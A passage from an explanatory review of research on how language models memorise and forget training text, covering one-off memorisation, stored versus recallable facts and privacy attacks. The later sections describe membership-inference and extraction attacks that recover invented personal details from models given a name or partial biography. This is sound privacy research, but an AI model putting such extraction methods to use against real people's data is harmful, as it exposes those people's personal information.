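Larger models also learn faster, which neither explanation accounts for. Nguyen and colleagues found that these models needed fewer occurrences to memorise a random sequence, even though the sequences had no pattern to exploit. Larger models may thus keep more rare material partly because each occurrence leaves a stronger initial memory. Even so, when the researchers replaced all the sequences halfway through training, the models memorised the new set faster than the first but had forgotten the first set by the end.

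## Can a model memorise a text it has seen only once?

Language models can recite some texts that appear only once in their training data, but researchers who examined such texts found that most resembled other texts in the data or were easy to predict. After training once on an entirely new text, a model could repeat only a few words of it. There is still a theoretical reason to expect accurate models to memorise some examples that occur only once.

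### Why one-off examples can be worth memorising

The argument comes from *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) and concerns classifiers, programs that assign a label to each example. Suppose a classifier learns from 1,000 labelled photos to name the family of the bird in a photo. Besides the common species, there are 100 uncommon ones, each appearing in 1 in 1,000 bird photos, and 1,000 very rare ones, each appearing in 1 in 10,000.

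On average, about 37 of the uncommon species and 90 of the very rare ones will appear in the training photos exactly once. If nothing else in the data reveals their families, learning the 37 labels raises accuracy on new photos by 3.7 percentage points, while learning the other 90 adds only 0.9. A single photo doesn't show whether a species is uncommon or very rare, so the classifier has to learn all 127 labels to gain the 3.7 points.

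Feldman proves a general version of this:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (number of one-off examples the classifier gets wrong)

Here τ is the average frequency of the kinds of example that have appeared exactly once, which is about 0.036% for the birds. Feldman's illustration has 50,000 kinds of example, and the *i*-th most common is 1/*i* times as frequent as the first. The classifier trains on 50,000 examples, and about 17% of the training examples are one-offs. With ten equally common labels, a classifier that guesses on the one-offs gets a tenth of them right and loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy, on top of an unavoidable error of about 15%.

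The result assumes that the rest of the data doesn't reveal the label, and that learning one example helps with others of the same kind. It also assumes that enough of the data comes from kinds that each have a frequency of about 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. If every rare kind were far rarer than that, memorising examples seen only once would bring almost no benefit.

The argument has two limits for language models. The first is that it concerns only the memorisation of labels, which Feldman defines counterfactually. For Maren Tolvik's page, the equivalent is being able to name Hammerfest as her home town, which does not require reciting the page. Later researchers proved that some tasks require a model to memorise information about whole examples, but according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear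 how far such results extend to typical datasets.

The second limit is that the theorem describes what the most accurate classifier would do, which a network may not achieve after one update. A text that occurs once in the pretraining data usually contributes to only one update, whereas the image classifiers that prompted Feldman's work train many times on every picture, including those that occur once in the dataset.

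### Texts that look rarer than they are

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) sampled texts that the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights could continue word for word for at least 32 tokens. They estimated that about 94% of these texts appeared at least once per 5 million training sequences, or roughly 20 times in all the training data. They sorted the remaining 6% into four types by hand.

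| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | Standard program code built around a name given in the prompt |
| Variation | 21% | A Bible verse that appears elsewhere with different spacing or punctuation |
| Induction | 17% | Rows of numbers that rise by one |
| Composition | 8% | A list of drug names followed by their abbreviations |

The published examples each occur only once or twice in the training data. A checkpoint saved before the model trained on them could already produce each text or a close variant, so the model had either learned most of the wording elsewhere or could work it out from the prompt.

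Even an accurate count can understate how often a Pythia model trained on a text. The full run makes about one and a half passes over the deduplicated collection, so the final model trained on roughly half of the texts twice.

Near-duplicates, which are copies with a few words changed, are a more general problem. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted artificial passages of 100 tokens into books, then fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion weights on those books. They used a membership test to compare the inserted passages with similar ones the model had not seen. The test ranked the inserted passage higher in 59% of comparisons when it had occurred once, and in 90% when it had occurred ten times. The figure was still 87% when they changed four tokens in each of nine of the ten copies, and 68% when they changed about a third of the tokens.

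If a model learns from ten slightly different versions of a passage, an exact count of any one version would record only one occurrence. Shilov and colleagues looked for near-duplicates in the Pile, the collection used to train Pythia. Of the sequences that had exact duplicates, almost 30% also had at least one near-duplicate with no more than four tokens changed. The share could differ for texts with no exact duplicates.

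*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tests the effect of exact copies. The researchers found 1,000 sequences that an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights could complete word for word, many of them from software licences. They removed every exact copy of these sequences from the training data and trained the model again. The retrained model could still complete a significant fraction of the sequences.

A similar explanation probably applies to some of the texts in Leybzon (2024), *The Impact of Training Order on Memorization and Forgetting*. Leybzon tested OLMo-7B on the openings of 1.2 million training documents at checkpoints 5,000 steps apart. The model could complete 1,127 of them at every checkpoint after the start. The first of these checkpoints came less than 1% of the way through training, so the model had probably not yet trained on most of those documents. Leybzon had removed duplicates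 within the sample, but copies remained elsewhere in the training data. Many of the texts that stayed memorised for most of training also followed a template.

### A new text, inserted once

Huang and colleagues also tested directly whether a model memorises a passage it has seen only once. They took 16 passages published after the Pile was collected and checked that none shared more than 50 consecutive characters with it. They briefly resumed Pythia's training from step 80,000, inserting each passage into the first batch. Over the next 200 steps, they prompted the model with many different stretches of the passage and recorded the longest continuation it reproduced exactly.

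With 128 sequences per batch, the longest continuation the 6.9-billion-weight model repeated averaged 12 tokens at its peak, or about nine words. When the researchers shuffled a passage's tokens into random order, the model repeated only about five. Some of these tokens may have matched by chance, since the measure takes the best result from many prompts.

The set-up made memorisation easier than it would be in pretraining. The passage made up one part in 128 of its batch, but would make up only about one part in 9,400 of a normal Pythia batch. The learning rate was about twice the normal value for that point in training, and the researchers started with a fresh optimiser, which gives the first few batches an unusually large effect. Models also repeated less of the passage as the batch size increased. Huang and colleagues conclude that Pythia models of this size or smaller are extremely unlikely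 to memorise an arbitrary sequence after one occurrence in pretraining.

### Memories that seem to return

By contrast, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* that models can retain a text after a single occurrence, appear to forget it, and later produce it without training on it again. They call this latent memorisation. (Duan, Khona and colleagues are not the team that tested membership inference.)

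They mainly studied the Pythia model with 1 billion weights, and repeated some tests on Amber, a model with 7 billion. They chose texts from early in training, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each, and compared the next 64 tokens it produced with the original. They scored the match by edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one version into the other.

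To exclude repetitive texts, they dropped any that a standard compression program could shrink by more than about 20%. They used deduplicated training data and, in a further check, removed any text that shared a run of 30 or more tokens with another sequence from the period they studied.

Between steps 10,000 and 43,000, the edit distances fluctuated with no overall trend. Some texts went from more than 50 edits at step 10,000 to fewer than 10 within the next 10,000 steps. Duan and colleagues suspected that these texts were already stored at step 10,000 and that further training had only made them easier to recover, much as random changes to the weights might.

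To test this, the researchers added a small random number to every weight, repeated this 200 times from the same checkpoint, and kept the output closest to the original text. At step 10,000, the best outputs from the altered models came about as close to these texts as the unaltered model's did at step 19,000. The method failed on texts that the model had trained on but never reproduced, and on texts it had not yet seen. Sampling 200 continuations from the unaltered model at each of four levels of randomness did not reliably recover the hidden texts. The model had a much lower loss on the hidden texts than on the other two groups, so loss may offer a simpler way to find them.

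These tests are good evidence that the model was close to producing the texts before it did so, but much weaker evidence that it had learned them from a single occurrence. The researchers selected the hidden texts because a later checkpoint came close to reproducing them, but didn't select the unseen texts this way. A fairer comparison would use unseen texts that some checkpoint nearly reproduces before it has been trained on them. Huang and colleagues found that such texts exist, and random changes to the weights might make the model produce them too.

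The filters could also have missed templates. A template with one token changed in every 25 would avoid a 30-token match. Compression detects repetition only within a text, so a disclaimer found on thousands of websites can still look complex. Both examples in the paper's main table look like boilerplate. One is a blog's disclaimer about product claims, and the other is an automatic notice directing Spanish speakers to another chat channel. At later checkpoints, the model added an instruction for joining the channel that is not in the original notice, which suggests that it had learned from other versions.

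The lack of an overall trend in edit distance is at best weak evidence against forgetting. The model had memorised only a small fraction of the texts at either of the first two checkpoints, so there was little for it to forget. Any rapid early forgetting may also have ended by step 10,000.

A model may begin to produce a string it has seen only once after training on later text that only partly overlaps with it. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on text containing email addresses that each occurred once. The model failed to produce some addresses soon after training on them but produced them at later checkpoints. The researchers identified 177 such cases, removed text containing the same names from the later training data, and retrained the model. They could then extract only 10 of the addresses.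 When a model produces a text it earlier failed to produce, this is therefore weak evidence that it kept a hidden memory of the text, unless researchers have ruled out partial overlaps with later training data.

### A dispute about facts or about definitions?

Much of the disagreement is about how to define memorisation. Duan and colleagues treat a text as memorised if it has no long exact duplicate and the model later nearly reproduces it. Huang and colleagues also ask whether the model could have produced the text without training on that occurrence, which can rule out templated text that meets the first definition.

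A single occurrence can also enable a model to reproduce a text that it could already almost reproduce. Suppose a model predicts every token of a disclaimer correctly except one, to which it gives a probability of 30%, while a wrong token has 32%. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token. If training on the disclaimer once raises the correct token to 33%, the model can reproduce the whole text, even though that occurrence supplied very little of the information needed to do so. Small weight changes from training on unrelated text could also make the disclaimer disappear from the output and return.

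It is still unclear whether an entirely new text can leave a hidden memory that emerges much later. Huang and colleagues followed their passages for only 200 steps, so they could not have seen such a memory emerge. Duan and colleagues followed texts for much longer but did not compare models trained with and without those texts.

The documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted at random give a better estimate of how much a model retains after seeing a text once. Their average final gain was 0.023 per token, which would make a 64-token passage about four times as likely. This is far too little for a model to recite an ordinary new passage, whose probability might start around 10⁻⁸³. The model could still have retained a few texts unusually well, which the average would not show.

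The same doubt about templates applies to the rare memorised passages that Eichin and colleagues studied. Their filters for code and repetition would exclude many of the cases that Huang and colleagues found. But Eichin and colleagues describe no check for near-duplicates or prose templates, so a disclaimer or a slightly altered Bible verse could remain. Testing checkpoints from before each passage's first occurrence would help to resolve this doubt.

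None of these experiments rules out that much larger models can memorise a text they have seen only once. The largest model that Huang and colleagues tested has 6.9 billion weights, while some current models have more than a trillion. In a separate experiment with repeated insertions, they found that a larger model memorised longer passages even after fewer occurrences, and that later checkpoints memorised more than earlier ones. A copy of their smallest model could predict about a quarter of the tokens in the passages the original had memorised, without having trained on those passages. A model that predicts text better has less left to learn from a passage before it can recite the whole.

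## Is a forgotten fact gone or only hard to recall?

A model that cannot answer a question about a fact may still reproduce the fact when given the text that led up to it in training. In one large test, the strongest models could do this for nearly all the Wikipedia facts, including those from little-read pages. Many of their wrong answers therefore do not come from missing knowledge. Further training can also make facts temporarily hard to recall. There is much less evidence that a fact seen only once or twice in pretraining remains stored when the model cannot recall it.

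### Encoded facts and known facts

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. To test whether a model had encoded this fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia text that precedes Paterson's name and asked it to continue. In a second test, they replaced the unfinished sentence with a question about the bassist. They counted the fact as encoded if the model passed either test.

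A fact counted as known only if the model passed all four questions that came without the Wikipedia text. Two asked for the bassist in different words. The other two reversed the direction and asked which band Paterson formed with the three musicians. To pass a question, the model had to get more than half of eight sampled answers right, leaving out answers that were vague or only partly right.

Many models can generate text, often step-by-step reasoning, before their final answer. The researchers call this thinking. They switched it off for the encoding tests so that the model had less chance to work out an answer it had not stored. They ran the four questions with and without thinking.

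| Model | Encoded | Encoded and recalled directly | Encoded and recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

GPT-5 and the two Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts, but GPT-5 failed to directly recall about a third of the facts it had encoded, and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about a quarter.

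Calderon and colleagues' figures for the Gemma 3 family suggest that making a model larger increases what it encodes and also improves recall, although they argue that it does not necessarily improve recall. Facts that were encoded but not recalled rose from 13% of the total in the smallest model to 32% in the largest, but the largest model had encoded five times as many facts. Among encoded facts, the share recalled directly rose from 6% to 47%.

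There appear to be no published results on this benchmark for models newer than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Google Research's blog post about the study, *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, also discusses only Gemini 3 and GPT-5 as examples. The closest evidence on newer models comes from Pan and colleagues, who asked about facts on which two sources disagree. With additional reasoning, some leading models gave both accounts on a substantially larger share of questions. This also suggests that the models had knowledge they did not immediately produce, although the researchers did not separately test whether the models had encoded the facts.

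### Facts from little-read pages

To study rare facts, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-read fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-read fifth. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Pro.

| Source of the facts | Encoded | Encoded facts recalled directly | Encoded facts recalled when thinking is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-read pages | 99.5% | 84.6% | 95.9% |
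| Least-read pages | 94.5% | 63.3% | 83.4% |

The gap between popular and unpopular pages was 5 points for encoding and about 21 points for direct recall. The researchers conclude that the strongest models store most rare facts and that the main difficulty is recalling them. For every 100 facts from the least-read pages, Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode five or six, and it encoded another 35 but could not recall them directly.

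Rarity affected encoding too. Comparing the sizes of the two gaps exaggerates the contrast between encoding and recall, because encoding rates close to 100% leave little room for a difference. Gemini 3 Pro was 11 times as likely to fail to encode a fact from a little-read page as one from a popular page (5.5% against 0.5%), but only 2.4 times as likely to fail to recall one it had encoded (36.7% against 15.4%).

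The two tests also set different standards. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it answers all four questions correctly. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of passing each task or question about a popular fact and an 85% chance for a rare one, and that the results are independent. It would then count as encoding 99.8% of popular facts and 97.8% of rare ones, but as knowing 81% and 52%. A 10-point difference on each task or question would become a 2-point gap in encoding and a 29-point gap in knowledge. In reality, a model that passes one task about a fact is more likely to pass the others, so the distortion is smaller.

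Scoring each direction separately gives a fairer measure of how often recall fails. GPT-5 passed both questions that followed the order of the Wikipedia text for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reversed questions for 74%. It passed all four for about 65%. Rewording a question made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons.

When models could choose from four options, they did no worse on the reversed questions than on the forward ones. This suggests that they had learned the connection in both directions but had trouble producing the name, although a model may also pick the right option by ruling out the others.

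The larger uncertainty is whether the rare facts were rare in the training data. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that page views are an imperfect stand-in for how often a fact appears, and they expect a more direct measure to strengthen the pattern. But many websites may copy a page that few people read. Gottesman and colleagues had already found that accuracy follows the number of relevant training passages more closely than it follows page views.

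The researchers also favoured well-documented facts. They looked for facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that they could test small models as well, then used web searches to discard any fact whose questions had several possible answers. The 94.5% figure therefore applies to facts from lesser-known Wikipedia pages, and is little evidence about a fact like Maren Tolvik's home town, which appears on a single obscure page.

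### Could the surrounding text give the answer away?

A model might also pass the encoding test by inferring the answer. If the Tolvik page mentioned a fishing family and a school in Norway's far north, a model could narrow her home town down to a few places without having trained on the page.

To limit guessing, Calderon and colleagues had another model reject answers that were easy to infer from the preceding text. The 14.3% encoding rate of the smallest Gemma 3 model suggests that few answers were obvious, though larger models are better at guessing. The researchers did not run the test on pages written after a model's training ended, which would show how often a model succeeds by inference alone. Cooper and colleagues made such a comparison for word-for-word memorisation.

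Results from models trained to think before answering give some indirect evidence that the encoding test detects stored facts. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with 5–20% of the facts it had not encoded. But Gemini 3 Pro had only about 40 unencoded facts, so its recovery rate for them is based on very few cases. The gap would also appear if some answers were simply easier to infer, both from the Wikipedia text and by thinking.

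A smaller cue would leave less room for inference. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gives a model only the first token of the answer and has it produce the rest. A correct first token can still make the rest easy to guess, as "Hammer" does for "fest". The researchers therefore compare the correct token with wrong first tokens that begin the same type of answer and were about as likely beforehand.

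### How thinking helps a model recall

Thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for the least-read pages and by 11.3 points for the most-read ones. This narrowed the gap between rare and popular facts, but only because there were more failures to correct among the rare ones. Thinking corrected about 55% of those failures, compared with 73% for popular facts.

Thinking can help a language model answer questions that need no calculation or chain of deductions, such as who played bass in a band, though it is not obvious why. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models on two sets of questions, with thinking switched on and off. They asked each question up to 100 times and measured how often at least one answer was right. Thinking improved this score for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

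Part of the benefit came from the extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. On a set of hard factual questions, accuracy on a single attempt was 20.6% without thinking, 26.2% with this filler and 27.9% with ordinary thinking. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so switching to thinking mode did not explain the whole improvement. Performance on these questions fell when the filler went beyond about 2,000 tokens.

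Recalling related facts also helped. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave the wrong name with thinking switched off, but found the right one after listing the earlier kings. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave the answer, and supplied the rest with thinking switched off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length, and the advantage held over many attempts.

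The related facts may work as cues, much as the original Wikipedia text does. They may also allow some inference, since a list of nine kings rules out nine wrong answers. But the model can invent related facts. Final answers to the hard questions were right 41.4% of the time when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. This is partly because harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained between attempts at the same question.

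Models do not necessarily think in the way that most helps recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that explicitly asking reasoning models to think step by step improved their recall, although they need no such prompt for mathematics. Training can also help models recall facts more reliably. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded models' own rare correct answers made them answer reliably with facts they had previously produced only occasionally.

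This works only if the model sometimes produces the answer. At a probability of 1.5 in 10,000, "Hammerfest" would come up about once in 6,700 attempts. A fact can have a measurable effect on a model and still come up too rarely for these methods to recover it in practice.

### Writing new facts over old ones

The tests on finished models cannot show whether a model has forgotten a fact, because a fact that is encoded but not recalled may never have been easy to recall. To look for forgetting, researchers can train a model further and compare its answers before and after.

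Some of these comparisons suggest that models become unable to recall a fact before they lose it. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on one subject reduced its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed the same or rose slightly. But those tests cover other facts, so this result alone does not show that the model could still recognise the answers it no longer produced.

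In another part of the study described earlier, O'Neill and colleagues taught 20 invented facts to Qwen3-4B, one after another. For example, they taught it that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools. When they taught each fact by repeating a single statement, the final model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first 19 facts, again far fewer than with varied examples.

They also tracked the log-probability of a sentence stating each fact. In 54 cases across three runs, the model failed every question at the end about a fact it had been taught by repetition. The sentences stating these facts had still kept a median of 69% of the log-probability they gained when the model first learned them. Of the 327 wrong answers about these facts, 225 contained something from a later fact. Learning the later facts seems to have changed the model's answers without removing all trace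 of the earlier ones.

A model may keep 69% of the gain but much less of its ability to answer. Suppose learning the Zorvathine fact raises the log-probability of its sentence from −25 to −5. If 69% of the gain remains, the log-probability is −11.2, and the sentence is about 500 times less likely than it was just after training. The model could easily fail every question about the fact at that point.

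Some of the remaining gain could also be general, because training on 20 short statements about strange invented things may lead the model to assign a higher probability to any such statement, including one it has never seen. Comparing the sentences with similar statements left out of training would separate this general effect from any gain specific to those sentences, but the researchers report no such comparison for log-probability. They also say they did not show that the forgotten facts can be recovered.

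Damage to the model as a whole may have contributed. After the models were taught 20 facts with varied examples, their average accuracy on a small set of unrelated tasks fell from 81% to 62%. They still answered 77% of questions when the prompt stated the relevant fact, so they had not lost the general ability to use facts. However, the researchers ran these checks only on models trained with varied examples, and most of the 54 failures occurred in models trained by repetition.

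### Facts that move together and facts that drift apart

Palit and colleagues provide stronger evidence that some facts survive, because the model's recall partly recovered in the experiment described earlier. Its recall of one set of biographies collapsed during training on new people, and slowly declined after the partial recovery. The researchers traced the collapse to a shift that affected all the old facts in the same way, and the slow decline to changes specific to each fact.

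Suppose a model scores Hammerfest 6, Oslo 4 and Lyon 1 as Tolvik's home town. Training on new people who all come from French cities then adds 6 to Lyon's score for everyone. The model now answers "Lyon" for Tolvik but still ranks Hammerfest above Oslo. Subtracting 6 from Lyon's score for everyone would restore the right answer, Hammerfest. If training instead lowers Hammerfest's score to 3 for Tolvik alone, no general correction can bring the fact back.

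The shared shift arises because the model processes questions about different people in a similar way. In a simplified network, the representation of every old fact moves at a rate of roughly:

common shift ≈ −α × average error on the new facts

Here α measures how much the facts' representations have in common. The shift is large if all the new answers come from one part of the vocabulary, because the errors then point in a similar direction. If the answers come from the whole vocabulary, the errors largely cancel and recall of the old facts declines only gradually.

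The recovery depends on normalisation, which keeps the size of each representation fixed, so a large shared component leaves a smaller part to distinguish one person from another. At first this lowers the loss by making the model less confident in its wrong guesses about the new people. Once the model has learned the right answers, the shared component raises the loss, so training shrinks it and the old facts become accessible again.

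To check this in a small language model, the researchers measured the average change in the output scores of all the old facts and subtracted it. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts and tracked 422 old facts that it had answered correctly beforehand. Recall of the old facts fell and later recovered when the new facts were about invented people with random employers and home cities, but it kept falling when the new facts were the manufacturers of real products.

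In both cases, removing the single strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix brought back most of the lost facts. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The old facts had therefore survived even where further training never brought them back, although this evidence comes from only one pretrained model.

### Fast changes in output, slow changes underneath

Later training can at first make knowledge hard to recall and, if it continues long enough, erase it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial language in which each symbol had several possible expansions, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the expansions. The models soon stopped producing the other expansions, but for far longer they could still interpret them in a prompt.

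The two kinds of forgetting responded differently to the learning rate, η. Because each step is about η in size and random steps mostly cancel, the number of steps needed to move a weight by a distance *d* is roughly:

- d/η for a steady push
- (d/η)² for random movement

A learning rate 10 times lower would make the first process take 10 times as long and the second 100 times as long. The measurements fitted this pattern. The time until a model stopped producing the old expansions was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the time until it lost the ability to interpret them was proportional to 1/η². Luo and colleagues conclude that a steady push changes the output, while accumulated random movement destroys the underlying representations. With sufficiently strong weight decay, models lost the ability to interpret the old expansions sooner.

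They found a similar sequence in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned only on English. It stopped writing French before step 100, but its internal representations of French began to deteriorate only later. If the researchers reintroduced French before that deterioration began, the model recovered it immediately. Afterwards, it relearned French much less easily. In larger models that write code, they saw this gap between losing the output and losing the representations only in limited cases.

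### From later training back to pretraining

These experiments began with facts or skills that the model had already learned well, so the knowledge could become hard to recall without being gone. A model usually doesn't learn a fact that well when it occurs only once in pretraining, so it could never have answered a question about that fact.

Chang and colleagues also measured this decline on sentences taken word for word from the inserted passages. The model was losing the fact even when given its original context as a cue, rather than storing the fact and failing only on unfamiliar questions.

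A shared shift could still temporarily lower the log-probability of such a sentence. But Palit and colleagues found a sudden collapse only when the new answers came from a narrow part of the vocabulary. Pretraining text is much more varied, and developers shuffle it, so most of these shifts should cancel out. The forgetting that remains in their simplified network is gradual and specific to each fact, and it does not reverse.

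The experiment by Banaei and colleagues supports this interpretation. It compared models trained with and without the inserted documents, so a shift caused by the later text should have affected both models and largely cancelled out. Most of the gain from a single occurrence still faded, so the loss was probably specific to the inserted documents.

Slow forgetting can also build up more during pretraining than during fine-tuning. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 at a learning rate of 0.00001, whereas the Hubble models reached 0.0004 in pretraining. If the 1/η² pattern held across this range, random movement would do the same damage in 1/1,600 as many steps. The models and batches differ too much for that figure to be reliable, but a pretraining run lasts tens or hundreds of thousands of steps, most of them at much higher learning rates than in fine-tuning.

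Banaei and colleagues measured the average final gain from a single occurrence. If spread evenly across tokens, that gain would make a two-token name such as "Hammerfest" only about 5% more likely than if the model had never trained on the page. Surprising names probably gain more than the average token, but a fact that starts at a probability of 1 in 10,000 would need a far larger gain before we could expect a cue or a period of thinking to bring it out. Some rare facts may be exceptions, like the latent memories that Duan and colleagues reported for texts seen only once.

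## Does forgetting protect the privacy of people in the training data?

Forgetting gives people in the training data some protection, but this protection is uneven and not guaranteed. After enough further training, known attacks often fail to detect whether a model was trained on a particular text. The protection is weakest for details that recur many times and for text that appears near the end of training.

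### Forgetting as the failure of an attack

Researchers who study catastrophic forgetting usually measure a model's accuracy. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, asked instead whether someone could still detect or extract a particular training example. They call any method of doing this, such as membership inference, a privacy attack. By their definition, a model has forgotten an example if:

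success rate of the attack, k steps after the last use of the example ≤ α

The researcher chooses the attack, the number of steps *k* and the acceptable success rate α. Suppose that 10,000 steps after the model last trained on the Tolvik page, a membership test is right about the page 58% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model counts as having forgotten the page if α is 60%, but not if α is 55%.

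An example that the attack never worked on counts as forgotten from the start. A better attack could also show that a "forgotten" example was detectable all along, so such experiments cannot prove that a model has forgotten anything.

Accuracy alone can make a model look safer than it is. In one image experiment, accuracy on the inserted examples had levelled off after 20,000 steps, which suggested that the model had completely forgotten them. Yet about 70% of the examples the attack flagged as training data were in the training data, compared with 50% for guessing.

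### Images, speech and random text

To measure forgetting, Jagielski and colleagues trained one model with some extra examples and another without them. They then continued training both models on ordinary data while checking how well an attack could detect the extra examples. They focused on examples that a model could learn only by memorising them, because results for typical examples would understate the risk to the most exposed people.

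One method trained the model on the examples at a single chosen step, as might happen during one pass over a huge dataset. The other mixed the examples into the data for many passes and then removed them, which resembles pretraining on sensitive data and then fine-tuning on something else. In the image model, both methods led to similar rates of forgetting when the number of repeats was the same.

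| Model | Repeats of each example | Soon after the last use | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 1 | Precision below 70% within 200 steps | – |
| Image classifier | 10 | Precision very high | Below 70% after about 20,000 steps |
| Speech recogniser | 20 | Exposure score 14.0 | 5.6 after 10,000 steps, about 2 after 50,000 |
| Language model, 110 million weights | 1 to 100 | Exposure score up to about 2 | About 1 within 10,000 steps |

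A secret the model has never seen has an exposure score of about 1. The speech recogniser's secrets fell in exposure from 14.0 to 5.6, which made them about 330 times harder to guess. Precision is the share of flagged examples that were in the training data. In all three kinds of model, examples repeated more often started out easier to detect and took longer to be forgotten.

The language-model result is the weakest of the three. A score of 2 puts a secret only in the top quarter of the possibilities, so the model had little to forget. The secrets were random tokens, and all copies of each one were in a single batch, so even 100 copies contributed to only one update. Copies spread over a pretraining run can leave a much stronger memory, as they did in the Hubble models.

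### Traces that never fade

Some learning methods do not forget at all. Jagielski and colleagues give an example using k-means, a method that sorts data into a fixed number of groups, each with a centre. The data cluster around −1, 0.03 and 1, but the program can form only two groups. It starts with ten points near −1 and ten near 1. In one version, it also receives a single point at −0.01.

That point is slightly closer to −1 than to 1, so it joins the left group and moves the group's centre to about −0.91. The program then receives 100 points from each cluster. The points near 0.03 are now closer to the left centre (0.94 away) than to the right one (0.97), so they join the left group. Without the extra point, they would have been 1.03 from the left centre and joined the right group.

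Once data points join a group, its centre moves towards them and they stay there. In 200 trials, an attacker who saw the final groups could tell with 97% accuracy whether the data had included the extra point. Neural networks can also settle into many different final states, so an early text might affect one permanently, but the researchers found no such effect in the large networks they attacked.

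The other counterexample is training with no randomness unknown to the attacker. An attacker who knows the contents and exact order of all the other training data can repeat the training with and without the target example, then compare the results with the real model. Against a small image classifier, this attack was still 97% accurate after 95 more passes through the data without the example.

A simple calculation shows why randomness makes a difference. Suppose a program estimates an average by adjusting its estimate after each example, with a learning rate of η:

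new estimate = (1 − 2η) × old estimate + 2η × example

Two runs start from zero with η = 0.01. The first example is 1 in one run and −1 in the other, so the estimates become 0.02 and −0.02, a gap of 0.04. If the later examples are the same in both runs, each one shrinks the gap by 2%. After 100 more steps the gap is 0.0053, and it never reaches exactly zero. An attacker who knows the later examples can calculate both outcomes and see which one matches the final estimate.

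Now suppose the later examples are random draws with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker does not know them. They make each estimate vary by about 0.1, or 19 times the gap. The first example still affects the result, but the attacker can no longer tell its effect apart from theirs.

Jagielski and colleagues prove a general version for data that follow a normal distribution. The limit on the difference between the two runs' possible outcomes is proportional to v²/k, where *v* is the size of the first example and *k* is the number of later steps. An example ten times as large therefore needs 100 times as many steps to reach the same limit. This agrees with their finding that the image classifier forgot difficult examples more slowly than easy ones. It also suggests that people with unusual details may get less protection.

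Few attackers could repeat the training of a large commercial model, because they would need its secret data and enormous computing power. But the result means that forgetting can hide a person's data without deleting it, and how well the data is hidden depends on what the attacker knows.

### Personal details in the Hubble models

Wei and colleagues tested how much personal information an attacker could extract from the Hubble models. They had inserted invented biographies into the training data, each giving a person's nationality, birthplace, date of birth, university, occupation, email address and a long identification code. They also inserted the opening sentences of real European Court of Human Rights cases, which describe the people who brought the cases.

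The results depended heavily on what the attacker already knew. In the model with 8 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, an attacker who had most of a biography could obtain a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy after 16 occurrences. Accuracy was much lower when the attacker had only a name. Details that came later in the biography were generally the hardest to obtain from a name and nationality, because the prompt then differed more from the original text.

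Some kinds of information did not follow this pattern:

- **Occupations.** Given a name and nationality, the models picked the right occupation from ten options less than half the time, even for people whose biographies had occurred very often. They identified the other details almost perfectly.
- **Email addresses.** The models could often reproduce these even when the prompt gave little other information.
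- **Identification codes.** The models could complete a code when given the preceding biography, but not when given only a name. They continued with a generic statement instead.

A model that fails to give one detail may still reveal another from the same page. Wei and colleagues treat all their results as lower bounds, because a different prompt might have revealed more.

Removing exact duplicates would not fully solve the problem. The researchers trained another model with 8 billion weights on reworded versions of the biographies. For people who appeared many times, attacks that used only a name worked better on this model than on the one trained on identical copies. Varied wording seems to have helped the model connect the details with the person.

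Personal information can also leak indirectly. Wei and colleagues inserted chats between people playing assigned characters into the training data, but left out the character descriptions. The models were hardly better than chance at picking the right description from ten when given a username. But the best model could pick the right username from a description 34% of the time for chats that had occurred 64 times, compared with 10% for guessing.

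### A person mentioned only once

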